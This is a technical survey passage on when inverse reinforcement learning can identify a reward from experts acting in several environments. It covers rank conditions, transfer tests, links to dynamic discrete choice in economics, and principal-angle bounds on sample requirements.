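Let d₁ = v₁(B) − v₁(A) and d₂ = v₂(B) − v₂(A). Subtracting the first equation from the third gives 0.1(d₁ − d₂) = −0.0818, so d₂ = d₁ + 0.818. Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.9d₁ + 0.45d₂ = −0.0818. Solving these two equations gives d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 1.818. B's advantage over A is larger when the switch is unreliable, because an agent in A takes longer to get out.

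If we set v₁(A) = 0, then v₁(B) = 1, and the first formula gives −1.24 for both actions in A and −0.24 for both actions in B. These are the true rewards of 0 and 1, with 1.24 subtracted from each. The observer also learns from the calculation that the reward doesn't depend on the action, without having assumed it.

The sum of the second and fourth equations equals the sum of the first and third, so only three of the four are independent. The rank is 3, which is 2|S| − 1. If the second environment were a copy of the first, all four right-hand sides would be zero and the equations would only require v₁ = v₂. The rank would be 2, and d₁ could be anything.

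If one environment has the original wiring and γ = 0.9 in both, any change to where the buttons lead in the other gives rank 3, including crossing the wires. Some other pairs give only rank 2, even though their dynamics clearly differ. For example, suppose that "switch" works half the time in one environment, while in the other "switch" always works but "stay" fails one time in twenty. Neither expert's policy changes if an observer adds −0.095 to the reward for staying in A, −0.95 for switching out of A, 0.095 for staying in B and 0.95 for switching out of B, or the same multiple of all four numbers. Adding −20 times these numbers gives a reward that fits both experts perfectly but makes an agent in the original wiring leave A with probability 0.31 instead of 0.711.

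### Adding a third environment

A third environment adds an unknown value function v₃ and another |A||S| equations, which set its formula for the reward equal to the first environment's. The matrix then has 3|S| columns, and Rolland and colleagues show that three experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank is 3|S| − 1. The same pattern holds for any number of experts.

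One of their examples, with three states and two actions, shows that three experts can identify a reward that two cannot. The experts share the same dynamics and differ only in their discount factors. The two actions differ only in how they divide probability between states 1 and 2, so the chance of reaching state 3 is the same under both. With two discount factors the rank is 4, one short of the required 5. Adding a third discount factor raises the rank to 8, the required 3 × 3 − 1.

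Adding environments doesn't always determine the reward. Exogenous variables such as the weather keep the rank below the maximum however many experts the observer adds. The same happens on the chequered floor if every move changes the colour of the robot's tile, because a bonus that depends on colour can then be a shaping term in all the environments at once.

### Patience and deadlines

The test is simpler when two experts share their dynamics and differ only in their discount factors. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is then identified up to a constant exactly when the stacked differences T(a₁) − T(a₂), …, T(a₁) − T(a_k) have rank |S| − 1, meaning that only constant functions of the next state have the same average under every action. In the two-state world, "stay" and "switch" lead to different states, so the condition holds, and demonstrations from a patient expert and an impatient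 one would identify the reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues had found the same condition for a different problem, recovering a state-only reward from one expert. They extend Fu and colleagues' result on linked states to random transitions, provided that each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states. If the condition on the stacked differences holds, an analyst who has demonstrations under two discount factors doesn't need to assume that the reward depends only on the state.

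They also study a one-dimensional control problem where the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus noise, and the reward is quadratic. They state that two different discount factors are always enough to determine the reward, but this is true only if the action shifts the average next state. Otherwise, a reward term proportional to the state is a shaping term at both discount factors.

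An expert with a deadline can reveal the reward in a single environment. Suppose the agent in the two-state world has a fixed number of steps and gains nothing afterwards. On its last step, only the immediate reward matters, and it presses each button half the time, so the observer learns that the buttons earn the same reward. One step earlier, it leaves A with probability 0.711, so B must be worth 1 more than A on the last step. Only one reward remains to be earned at that point, so the reward in B is 1 higher than in A. The deadline makes the expert plan over different numbers of steps, which has much the same effect as changing the discount factor.

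For the general case, Cao and colleagues list every sequence of actions the expert could take from the start and compute the expected discounted time the expert would spend in each state under each sequence. The deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the matrix of these times has rank |S| and if there is some number of steps after which the expert could be in any state. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know any reward given at the end. The observer also needs many short recordings, because the policy changes from step to step. In economics, Arcidiacono and Miller (2013) likewise rely on payoffs being stable over time to recover them from choices.

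### Checks on random and grid environments

Cao and colleagues tested their result on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave a program the exact policy of one expert, with a discount factor of 0.95, and had it search for a reward that reproduced the policy. From six random starting points, the program matched the policy almost perfectly but learned a wrong reward. After they added the policy of a second expert, with a discount factor of 0.25, it consistently found the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. They attribute the remaining error to the search algorithm.

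Rolland and colleagues computed the rank of M for randomly generated transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions, which gave M 90 rows and 36 columns. Across 100 random seeds, the rank was always 35, the maximum possible. This is limited evidence about real environments, because random matrices almost never contain the exact coincidences that lower the rank. In real environments, walls, weather and actions with the same effect can produce such coincidences.

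In their second, more structured experiment, an agent moved up, down, left or right on a 10 × 10 grid. It moved as intended with probability 1 − α and otherwise moved to a random neighbouring cell. The two environments had α = 0.4 and α = 0.2, both with discount factor γ = 0.9. To make the reward depend on the action, they subtracted 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. M had rank 199, as the test requires for 100 states, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. The same happened when they kept α fixed and changed γ.

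The border of this grid helps determine the reward. An agent that pushes against the edge stays where it is, which breaks the strict alternation of colours that prevents the observer from identifying the reward on the chequered floor. If the grid wrapped round at the edges and had the same even number of cells on each side, demonstrations at both noise levels would not rule out a colour bonus.

### What the observer must know

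The theorem assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. In principle, the observer could learn them by watching for long enough, because a soft-optimal expert eventually tries every action in every state it keeps returning to, and the observer can count the choices and their outcomes. But in the two-state example, the answer depends on distinguishing 0.711 from 0.694, and a hundred recorded choices are too few for that. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when the experts are only approximately optimal, the learned reward can transfer badly even if M has rank 2|S| − 1.

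The observer must also know λ. If both experts have the same unknown λ, the recovered reward is only rescaled and shifted, which does not change how policies rank by reward.

Experts with different values of λ are a worse problem. Suppose the second expert, the one with the unreliable switch, has λ = 2, while the observer assumes 1 for both. This expert leaves A with probability 0.601. The four equations still have an exact solution, but it puts B above A by 6 in the first environment, instead of by 1. Relative to staying in A, the recovered reward is −4.5 for switching out of A, 1.5 for staying in B and 6 for switching out of B. The true values are 0, 1 and 1. Because the equations hold exactly, the observer has no sign of the mistake. With more actions there would be more equations than unknowns, and a wrong λ would usually leave some equations unsatisfied.

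Rolland and colleagues show that the same rank condition holds if the expert's bonus for randomness is another strongly concave function of the policy instead of entropy, as long as the observer knows which one. Only the term λ log π changes. The theorem does not cover experts who always take the best action, or who usually do but pick a random action at a small fixed rate, because their choices show which action is best but not by how much.

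Finally, the two environments must have the same states and actions, because each row of M compares one state and action across both. Two robots with different joints don't have the same states, so the test doesn't apply to them directly.

### The same idea in economics

Economists had a version of the rank condition more than a decade earlier. Tang (2009), in *Rationalizable Counterfactual Choice Probabilities in Dynamic Binary Choice Processes*, studied agents who choose between two actions, 0 and 1, in K states. The analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the private shocks, but not the agents' payoffs. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Rolland and colleagues cite this work.

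Tang eliminates the value function. In the notation used here, the formula for the reward gives v = (I − γT(a))⁻¹ (r(a) − λ log π(a)) for each action, where r(a) lists the rewards of action a in all the states. Both actions must give the same v, so

(I − γT(1))⁻¹ r(1) − (I − γT(0))⁻¹ r(0) = a vector that the analyst can compute from the policy.

The left side is the difference in value between always choosing action 1 and always choosing action 0. Each environment gives K such equations in the same 2K unknown rewards. The rank of the stacked system is at most 2K − 1, again because the constant can't be determined. Tang proves that when the rank reaches this maximum, the analyst can recover all the rewards after fixing one of them. Rolland and colleagues' system adds an unknown value function for each environment, whereas this one keeps the same unknowns. With two actions, both tests determine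 whether the reward is identified up to a constant.

The paper's example comes from John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance and decided when to replace each engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement. A second manager whose buses serve a different route faces a different distribution of miles per period. If both managers have the same costs, their records come from different dynamics with a shared reward.

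Tang also derives a test of the model. In an example with three states, the two actions move the agent around the states in opposite directions in the first environment and randomly in the second. The six equations have rank 5, so they identify the payoffs and leave one equation over for the test. If the shocks are of the kind that produces a soft-optimal policy, this equation requires the product of the odds of choosing action 1 in the three states to be the same in both environments. If the products differ, no shared payoffs can explain the choices.

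A second environment also replaces the common assumption in economics that one action, the anchor action, has zero reward in every state. In another three-state example, action 0's true rewards are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0. An analyst who assumes they are zero predicts that, under new transition probabilities, the agent will choose action 1 with probabilities 0.586, 0.357 and 0.808. Assuming half the true values gives 0.555, 0.364 and 0.830. Both assumptions fit the original choices perfectly, but neither prediction matches the one the true rewards give.

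All these results take the discount factor as given, which is a strong assumption for human experts. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) shows that with one environment and J states, the analyst needs at least J + 1 further restrictions to recover both the reward and the discount factor, J for the free value function and one for the discount factor. In *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, Abbring and Daljord (2020) look for circumstances that change what an agent can expect in the future but not what it earns now. Each such circumstance gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown.

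## 2022: transfer to new dynamics when the reward is not fully determined

Rolland and colleagues proved that the rank condition always fails when the environments contain an exogenous variable, such as the weather, customer demand or a stock index. They also showed that a partly known reward can still produce the right behaviour in some new environments, and gave a calculation for identifying them.

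### A variable that nobody controls

The next value of an exogenous variable e depends only on its present value. The variable may affect everything else, as rain affects how a car brakes. Its transition probabilities in environment m, written p_m(e'|e), may differ between environments.

Choose any function u(e), such as a bonus of 1 on every rainy day. It is a shaping term in environment m if some function w_m satisfies

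u(e) = w_m(e) − γ_m Σ_e' p_m(e'|e) w_m(e').

Such a function always exists. It is the total discounted bonus the agent can expect when the variable starts at e. The agent's actions don't affect e, so this total is the same for every policy. Adding the same u to the reward in all the environments therefore doesn't change what any expert does, although w_m differs between environments.

Suppose that in one town each day is equally likely to be rainy or dry, and in another each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the rain bonus is worth 5.5 in total from a rainy day in the first town and 4.5 from a dry one. In the second town it is worth 6.79 and 3.21. Putting either pair into the equation gives the same bonus, 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one. The residents of both towns would behave the same way whether they loved rain, hated it or didn't care.

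If e can take j values, at least j numbers remain undetermined, and only one of them is the harmless constant. With N experts, the rank is therefore at most N|S| − j, while identification requires N|S| − 1. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because the equation has a solution for every γ below 1.

The gap covers only rewards that depend on e alone. A driver who dislikes going fast in the rain cares about speed as well as rain, so slowing down can reveal that preference.

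### When the gap is harmless and when it isn't

If the agent still can't influence the weather in a new environment, the rain bonus is a shaping term there too. A policy trained with the bonus is then optimal for the true reward, even if the climate is very different. The bonus matters as soon as the agent gains some influence. For example, if a farm robot learns from farmers who depend on rainfall, the demonstrations don't determine its reward for wet soil. After someone installs sprinklers, the robot will water the fields or keep them dry depending on that arbitrary reward.

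Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour quantify the loss with an example that uses the same rewards, γ and λ as the two-state world. In the training environment, the next state is A with probability 0.75 whichever button the agent presses. The expert presses both buttons equally often, so the reversed reward, with −1 in B, fits the demonstrations perfectly.

Suppose that the agent can choose between staying in A and moving to B, and can never leave B. At each step, an agent in A moves to B with probability 0.79 under the true reward and 0.04 under the reversed reward. An agent that starts in A loses 9.6 and one that starts in B loses nothing, so with both starts equally likely the average loss is 4.81, as the paper reports. The printed formula for the new dynamics appears to have the two states swapped, since it gives a loss of only about 1.1.

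### Testing one new environment at a time

Someone interested in one particular new environment does not need to identify the reward fully, so Rolland and colleagues set a weaker goal. They say that two training environments generalise to a target environment if every reward that fits both experts produces an optimal policy in the target, even if the reward remains ambiguous.

Their test imagines a third expert acting in the target. If watching this expert would rule out none of the remaining rewards, then all of those rewards lead to the right behaviour in the target. Let M₁₂ be the matrix from the rank condition for the two training environments, and let M₁₂₃ be the larger matrix for three experts, with the target as the third environment. The training environments generalise to the target if and only if

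rank M₁₂ = rank M₁₂₃ − |S|.

The formula comes from counting the free parameters that remain after observing the experts. Two experts leave 2|S| − rank M₁₂, and three leave 3|S| − rank M₁₂₃. The third expert can never increase the count, because each pair (w₁, w₂) that solves the equations for the training environments has at most one matching w₃. Setting the two counts equal and rearranging gives the formula.

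When the counts are equal, every false addition to the reward that fits the training experts is also a shaping term in the target, so it can't change the policy there. When they differ, some false addition is not a shaping term in the target, so a reward that contains it fits both training experts but leads to a suboptimal policy in the target. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. The method extends to any number of training experts.

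We can apply the test to the two-state world with weather. It now has four states, because A and B can each be rainy or dry. In one training environment, the actions work as they did originally and the weather is the first town's. In the other, "switch" works half the time and the weather is the second town's. M₁₂ has rank 6, one less than identification requires, because the demonstrations don't determine the rain bonus.

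Suppose the target has crossed wires and any weather that the agent can't influence. M₁₂₃ then has rank 10, and 10 − 4 = 6, so the target passes the test. The agent will correctly press the opposite buttons from the original expert. Now suppose the target has the original wiring, but pressing "switch" always brings rain the next day, while "stay" leaves rain and dry weather equally likely. The rank rises to 11, and 11 − 4 = 7, so the target fails the test. An agent whose learned reward contains a large rain bonus would keep pressing "switch" to get rain.

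The test uses the target's transition probabilities and discount factor but no demonstrations from it. Those probabilities must be known exactly, or the test can pass when it should fail. If the analyst estimates the weather probabilities from records, rain will seem to depend very slightly on which button the agent pressed. That error raises the rank of M₁₂ from 6 to 7. With the rank of M₁₂₃ at 11, the equation then holds even for the target where the agent makes rain.

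Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors can change the rank, and they give a safer version of the basic rank condition. Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, measured by the largest factor by which their difference can stretch a vector. With k actions, the rank condition holds for the true matrices if the second smallest singular value of the estimated M₁₂ exceeds

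ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂).

A singular value measures how far M₁₂ is from losing rank. Here the threshold is 1.8ε, which the exogenous weather could never pass. The paper gives no such margin for the transfer test.

Even an exact pass applies only to the target that the analyst tested. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when a reward learned from demonstrations in one environment transfers to all nearby dynamics. They prove that this requires identifying the reward up to a constant, however small the neighbourhood. For example, any environment with weather is close to some in which the agent can slightly affect the weather. A learned reward with a false rain bonus can cause a large loss there, because the demonstrations don't limit the size of the bonus.

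Economists face the same question when they predict how people would respond to a new policy. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza‐Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, start from the same observation, that some predictions can be certain even when the payoffs are not. They also cover changes that Rolland's group doesn't consider, such as giving people new options. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues say in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the data fully determine only a narrow set of predictions, so they work out how much can be learned from the data about the rest.

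### Unseen winds on a grid

Rolland and colleagues ran the transfer test on their 10 × 10 grid after adding a wind that blows in one of four directions. The state consists of the cell and the wind direction, which gives 400 states. At each step the agent moves as before, with some noise, and the wind then pushes it one more cell. The wind direction is drawn afresh at each step from a fixed distribution, so it is exogenous. Each expert faces a different wind distribution, but they share a reward that depends on the cell and the direction of the move.

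They added experts one at a time and computed the ranks. Each of the first four reduced the ambiguity, but further experts did not, and the reward was still not identified. From the four experts' policies they recovered one of the rewards that fit, which looked clearly different from the true one, and used it to plan under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced. The resulting policy matched the one planned with the true reward.

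They conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions. A short calculation supports this if we assume that the wind recorded in the current state is the one that pushes the agent next. The environments then differ only in the probabilities of the next wind. One expert leaves 400 numbers free. Each further expert with a new wind distribution fixes 99 of them, one fewer than the number of cells, so 301 remain free after two experts, 202 after three and 103 after four. A wind distribution consists of four probabilities, so a fifth distribution is always a weighted combination of four sufficiently different ones (some weights may be negative), and a fifth expert fixes no more numbers.

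Only four of the 103 numbers are bonuses for particular wind directions. Nearly all the rest come from shaping terms based on the agent's position, which cancel in every environment because the agent moves by the same rules in all of them. A reward learned from the four experts can therefore be used to plan under any wind, but not with a new wall, because a wall changes where a move leads and the shaping terms would generally stop cancelling.

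The researchers also tried changing only the discount factor. Two experts in the same windy environment, one more patient than the other, were enough to predict the behaviour of an expert with a different discount factor. The researchers prove that this always works if some action commutes with all the others, meaning that the agent ends up in the same states with the same probabilities whichever action comes first. Moves on a grid commute except at the edges, where a blocked step makes the order matter, but the prediction still worked in this experiment. Without the condition, transfer isn't guaranteed. In the three-state example where it takes a third discount factor to identify the reward, a reward fitted to the first two experts can fail to predict the third.

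### A firm that invests

Their other experiment uses a standard model of corporate investment, taken from Strebulaev and Whited's work in finance. The state consists of a firm's capital k and a productivity shock z, and the action a is the rate of investment. A fraction δ of the capital wears out in each period, so next period's capital is (1 − δ)k + ak. The shock follows its own random path,

ln z' = ρ ln z + ε,

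where ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Nothing the firm does affects z. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of the shock, there are again 400 states, and the firm chooses among 20 rates of investment.

The two training environments have σ = 0.02 and σ = 0.04. The rank of M₁₂ is 552, below the 799 needed for identification, so 248 of the 800 unknowns remain free. The exogenous shock accounts for 20 of these, one for each of its levels. Much of the rest arises because capital responds to investment in the same way in both environments, so any shaping term based on capital alone fits both experts. Adding an expert with a different σ could not remove this ambiguity.

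The transfer test nevertheless succeeds for a target with σ = 0.6, fifteen times the larger training value, where the policy that Rolland and colleagues trained on the recovered reward matched the optimal policy. An economist could use this result to predict how the firm would act in a much more volatile market, even though the firm's reward is not fully determined.

The prediction depends on the firm having no control over its productivity, z. If the firm could spend money on research to raise z, the amount it spent would depend on the 20 free numbers for the levels of the shock. The experiment used exact policies computed from the model, so it confirms the algebra but does not test how well real firms fit the assumptions.

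### Restricting the reward to known features

Another way to deal with the free numbers is to restrict which rewards are allowed. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, as in the road and grass example, and no feature is a weighted sum of the others. A false reward then remains possible only if its difference from the true reward is a shaping term in both environments and also a weighted sum of the features.

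Rolland and colleagues turn this into another rank condition. They write f(a) for the matrix whose rows list the features of each state under action a, and add d columns for the unknown weights:

```
M_f =  [ I − γ₁T₁(a₁)     I − γ₂T₂(a₁)       0     ]
       [      ⋮                ⋮             ⋮     ]
       [ I − γ₁T₁(a_k)    I − γ₂T₂(a_k)      0     ]
       [ I − γ₁T₁(a₁)          0           f(a₁)   ]
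       [      ⋮                ⋮             ⋮     ]
       [ I − γ₁T₁(a_k)         0           f(a_k)  ]
```

The upper rows require the difference to be a shaping term in both environments, and the lower rows require it to be a weighted sum of the features. If some weighting of the features gives the same number everywhere, the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| + d − 1. If no weighting does, the observer recovers the reward, including the constant, when the rank is 2|S| + d.

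When the reward is a weighted sum of features, even one expert can be enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the corresponding condition for a single environment, which, without safety constraints, requires that no nonzero weighted sum of the features be a shaping term there. The condition also helps identify problematic features, such as "it is raining", whose weight cannot be determined from any number of experts.

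In the investment model, the firm's reward is its output, plus the capital left after wear, minus what it invests. These three quantities are the features, with true weights 1, 1 and −1. The first comes from a firm's income statement and the second from its balance sheet, so an analyst can interpret the weights. With σ = 0.02 and 0.04 as before, M_f has rank 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3. Using the three features removed an ambiguity of 248 numbers, and the program recovered the reward exactly.

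Based on the model's equations, this success seems fragile. Next period's capital k' is the sum of the second and third features, and present capital k is the second feature divided by 1 − δ, so k − γk' is a weighted sum of the features. It is also a shaping term in both environments, since δ and γ are the same in both. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, for example, the weights 1, 0.79 and −0.1 would fit both experts as well as the true weights do, and an analyst could conclude that investment costs the firm a tenth of its real price.

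In the experiment, rounding capital to 20 levels presumably broke the tie, because k' no longer equalled the sum of the two features exactly. A rounding error is enough to separate the two sets of weights when the policies are known exactly, but the weights would be very hard to tell apart if the policies were estimated from records. An expert with a different discount factor would separate them properly.

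The rank of M_f depends on the features and the transition probabilities, not on what the experts did, so it can be full even when the list of features is wrong. Usually a wrong list leaves the equations without an exact solution. The published procedure then returns the weights with the smallest squared error, without checking how large that error is. A large error is a warning that the list is missing something or that the experts don't share a reward. Other methods also return an answer when the list is wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the standard optimisation for soft-optimal experts finds the reward in the allowed class under which the expert looks least suboptimal.

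Some features can be omitted from the list without causing any error in the fit. If the demonstrators love rain and the list has no feature for it, the remaining features still fit their behaviour perfectly, because rain never affected their choices. The program returns a single exact reward in which rain is worth nothing. Without the features, the analyst would at least have known that the value of rain was undetermined.

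## 2024: finite demonstrations and environments that are too similar

Recorded demonstrations give an observer only estimates of the experts' policies, and the rank test does not measure how much errors in those estimates will distort the learned reward. Two environments can pass the test and still be so similar that ordinary sampling error produces a reward that is useless in others.

### A second environment that barely differs

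Consider two environments built from the earlier two-state world, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In the first, both buttons work. In the second, "switch" fails with probability p and leaves the agent where it is. For every p above zero, the rank is 3, as identification requires.

Let L₁ and L₂ be the log-odds with which the two experts press "switch" in A. Each expert's choices in B mirror its choices in A, so these two numbers describe both policies. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which the soft value of B exceeds that of A in the two environments. The four equations for this pair then reduce to two:

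(1 − γ)(d₂ − d₁) = L₁ − L₂

γd₁ − γ(1 − p)d₂ = L₁ − L₂

Using the first to eliminate d₂ gives

d₁ = (L₁ − L₂)(1 − γp) / ( γp(1 − γ) ).

Solving for the value gap therefore divides any error in L₁ − L₂ by γp, and here the factor 1 − γ makes the error about ten times larger still.

When p = 0.01, the experts press "switch" in A with probabilities 0.7109 and 0.7108. Suppose the observer knows the first probability exactly but estimates the second as 0.7128, an error of typical size with 50,000 recorded choices. The formula then gives d₁ ≈ −10 instead of the true value, 1. The resulting reward fits the first expert perfectly and the second to within 0.002. But it is almost the same as the one built earlier from v(A) = 10 and v(B) = 0, under which an agent with crossed wires keeps pressing "switch" in A forever.

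The next table gives the number of recorded choices the observer needs from each expert to estimate d₁ with a standard error of 0.1, pooling choices from both states. The angles in the third column measure how much the second environment differs from the original wiring.

| Second environment | Expert presses "switch" in A | Second principal angle | Error in L₁ − L₂ multiplied by | Choices needed per expert |
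|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wires crossed | 0.289 | 84° | 0.56 | 300 |
| "Switch" never works | 0.500 | 42° | 1.1 | 1,100 |
| Fails half the time | 0.694 | 2.7° | 12 | 143,000 |
| Fails 1 time in 10 | 0.709 | 0.31° | 101 | 9.9 million |
| Fails 1 time in 100 | 0.7108 | 0.03° | 1,101 | 1.2 billion |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show the same thing with their reversed reward, −1 in B, which made the agent lose 4.81 in the test environment. Their first expert lands in A with probability 0.75 whichever button it presses. For the second expert that probability is 0.25, or 0.25 + β if it presses one particular button in A. The rank is 3 for every β above zero, but when β is small the second expert presses both buttons almost equally often, so the reversed reward fits both experts almost perfectly.

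The two environments in this example leave nearly the same rewards unresolved, because the agent has almost no influence over where it lands in either. Yet their transition probabilities are very different, since the chance of landing in A drops from 75 to 25 per cent. Comparing transition probabilities is therefore a poor way to judge whether a pair of environments will be useful.

### Principal angles

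Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead compare the subspaces formed by the two environments' shaping terms. Each reward is a vector here, with one coordinate for each state-action pair.

Two planes that cross in ordinary space share a line, like two pages of an open book, and the angle between the pages shows how far apart they are. Principal angles extend this idea to subspaces of any dimension. First find the arrow in each subspace that makes the smallest possible angle with an arrow in the other. That is the first principal angle. Then repeat the search using only arrows at right angles to those already chosen, and continue until no dimensions are left. In symbols, the i-th angle satisfies

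cos θᵢ = max v·w,

where v and w are arrows of length 1, one from each subspace, at right angles to all the earlier choices.

Every environment's subspace contains the constant rewards, so the first angle is always zero. The second angle, θ₂, measures how close the two environments are to sharing a non-constant shaping term. It is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. The last angle, θ_max, is the largest angle that a shaping term of one environment can make with the other's subspace. In the two-state world each subspace has two dimensions, so θ₂ and θ_max are the same.

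A computer can find the angles quickly. For each environment, it stacks the matrices I − γT(a) for all actions a and finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of the stack. It puts each environment's vectors in the columns of a matrix, then multiplies the transpose of one matrix by the other. The singular values of the product are the cosines of the angles.

### What two experts guarantee

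Suppose a learner has found a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal, each with regret at most ε̂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the regret this reward can cause in any other environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. They measure regret per step, as the discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ.

The proof bounds the regret from using one reward in place of another in the same environment. Let x be the distance between the two rewards after subtracting the shaping term that brings them closest together. The regret lies between σx²/2 and x²/(2η), where σ and η are positive constants that depend on the problem. The lower bound means that low regret implies a small x, so good behaviour gives information about the reward. The upper bound means that a reward close to the true one, up to shaping, leads to good behaviour.

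1. Each expert loses at most ε̂ under the learned reward, so by the lower bound the learned and true rewards are within √(2ε̂/σ) of each other, apart from a shaping term of that expert's environment.
2. The learned reward therefore lies in a strip around the true reward's shifted subspace, and there is one such strip for each expert. Where two strips cross at a wide angle, their overlap is small. Where they are almost parallel, it is long and thin. Trigonometry puts the farthest point of the overlap at √(2ε̂/σ) / sin(θ₂/2) from the true reward, ignoring constants.
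3. The upper bound then limits the regret in any environment to

ε̂ / ( ησ sin²(θ₂/2) ).

When ε̂ = 0, this reduces to the rank condition, so any positive angle is enough. Otherwise, the size of the angle matters a great deal. In the two-state world, 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is 2.2 for crossed wires, about 1,800 when "switch" fails half the time, and about 16 million when it fails 1% of the time.

The other constants are also large. For the entropy bonus, with h = 1/(1 − γ), the full bound is

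ε̂ · 2h²D|S||A|^(2+h) exp(2Rh/λ) / ( ν²λ sin²(θ₂/2) ).

R is the largest reward allowed, D is the greatest distance between two allowed rewards, and ν is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. In the two-state world with crossed wires, a random starting state and rewards between −1 and 1, the number multiplying ε̂ is about 3 × 10¹⁸. Replacing the entropy bonus with a Tsallis entropy bonus removes the exponential and lowers this multiplier to about 4 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe their result as a sufficient condition for the worst case. The result shows how regret depends on the angle, but it can't be used to decide how many demonstrations to collect.

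With more than two experts, the bound uses the pair of environments with the largest second angle. If no pair identifies the reward but the whole group does, every pair has a second angle of zero, so the bound gives no guarantee.

### One expert and a nearby environment

A reward learned from one expert cannot transfer perfectly to all nearby dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 that it still transfers approximately, if there is a limit on how large the rewards can be. In a new environment the regret is at most

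(2/η) · max( 2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max ),

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one. The limit D matters because it caps the false part of the reward, such as a rain bonus.

The angle is small whenever the transition probabilities are close. Its sine is at most γ/(1 − γ) · √(|S|/|A|) times the size of the difference between the two sets of transition matrices.

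In the two-state world, suppose a learner fits one expert perfectly in the original wiring. If "switch" starts failing one time in a hundred, the bound limits the regret to 0.016 per step, when the expert earns about 1.3. If it fails one time in ten, the bound is 1.9, which is more than the agent could lose by earning nothing. So for a reward learned from one expert, the bound is useful only when the changes are very small.

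### Learning from recorded paths

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm for finding a reward under which every expert is nearly optimal. It resembles the pooled maximum-entropy gradient, with a separate reward for every state and action in place of features. In each round, the program does the following:

1. For each environment, it trains a nearly soft-optimal policy for the current reward.
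2. It simulates that policy and records how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight.
3. It subtracts the expert's frequencies from the policy's and adds up the differences over all the environments.
4. It lowers the reward wherever the policies went too often and raises it where they went too seldom, then pulls the reward back inside the allowed set.

At the end it returns the average of the rewards from all the rounds.

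The guarantee covers rewards whose absolute values add up to at most 1. If each of K experts provides 128K log(6|S||A|/δ)/ε̂² recorded paths and training runs for 256K²/ε̂² rounds, then with probability at least 1 − δ every expert loses at most ε̂ under the learned reward. For a problem the size of the two-state world, with two experts, ε̂ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means about 158,000 paths of 55 steps from each expert and 102,400 rounds of training. Making ε̂ ten times smaller multiplies both the paths and the rounds by a hundred.

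If each expert falls short of optimal by up to ε_mis, the guarantee still holds with ε̂ + 2Kε_mis in place of ε̂. More demonstrations do not reduce the extra term. The two-expert bound divides both terms by sin²(θ₂/2), so similar environments magnify the experts' mistakes as well as the sampling error.

### Two winds on a small grid

The researchers tested the algorithm on a 6 × 6 grid with four moves. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The wind pushed the agent one cell further with probability β, which was 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 for both experts. Each expert supplied between 1,000 and a million paths of 100 steps. They repeated the experiment with 10 random rewards, each of which put +1 or −1 on ten state-action pairs. They ran 30,000 rounds, with λ = 0.3.

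They then trained policies on the learned reward in two unseen environments. One had a south wind at full strength. The other had no wind, but every button moved the agent in a new direction, so pressing "right" moved it down.

The second principal angle grew with the strength of the wind. As the angle grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one and regret fell in both test environments. The learned reward also came closer to the true one when the experts supplied more paths. The effect of the angle was stronger with the shifted buttons. At small angles the learned reward depended heavily on the program's random starting values, as we would expect if the demonstrations barely constrain some directions.

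The grid has only 144 rewards to learn, but a million paths amount to 100 million recorded choices per expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say the number of demonstrations needed is high. They blame overfitting, since the program is designed to match the experts' recorded frequencies exactly, including noise, and they suggest restricting the reward to fewer unknowns. The experiment supports the role of the angle, but it does not test the numbers in the theorem because it allowed rewards whose absolute values added up to 1,000, far outside the set that the guarantee covers.

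### Faster rates in 2026

The 2024 analysis probably overstates how much more data is needed when environments are similar. Its ε̂ shrinks like one over the square root of the number of paths, so the number of paths needed for a fixed regret grows like 1/sin⁴(θ₂/2), and halving a small angle requires sixteen times as many. In the two-state table, halving the angle requires only about four times as many choices.

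*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by the same two researchers, closes much of this gap for a single environment. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If error in each direction is counted according to how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to that direction, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of paths. If ε̂ fell at this rate in the two-expert bound, the number of paths would grow like 1/sin²(θ₂/2), which agrees with the table. The paper also proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can beat the 1/n rate for the weights when the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward is in the allowed set. Unlike the 2024 bounds, its results do not require every policy to visit every state.

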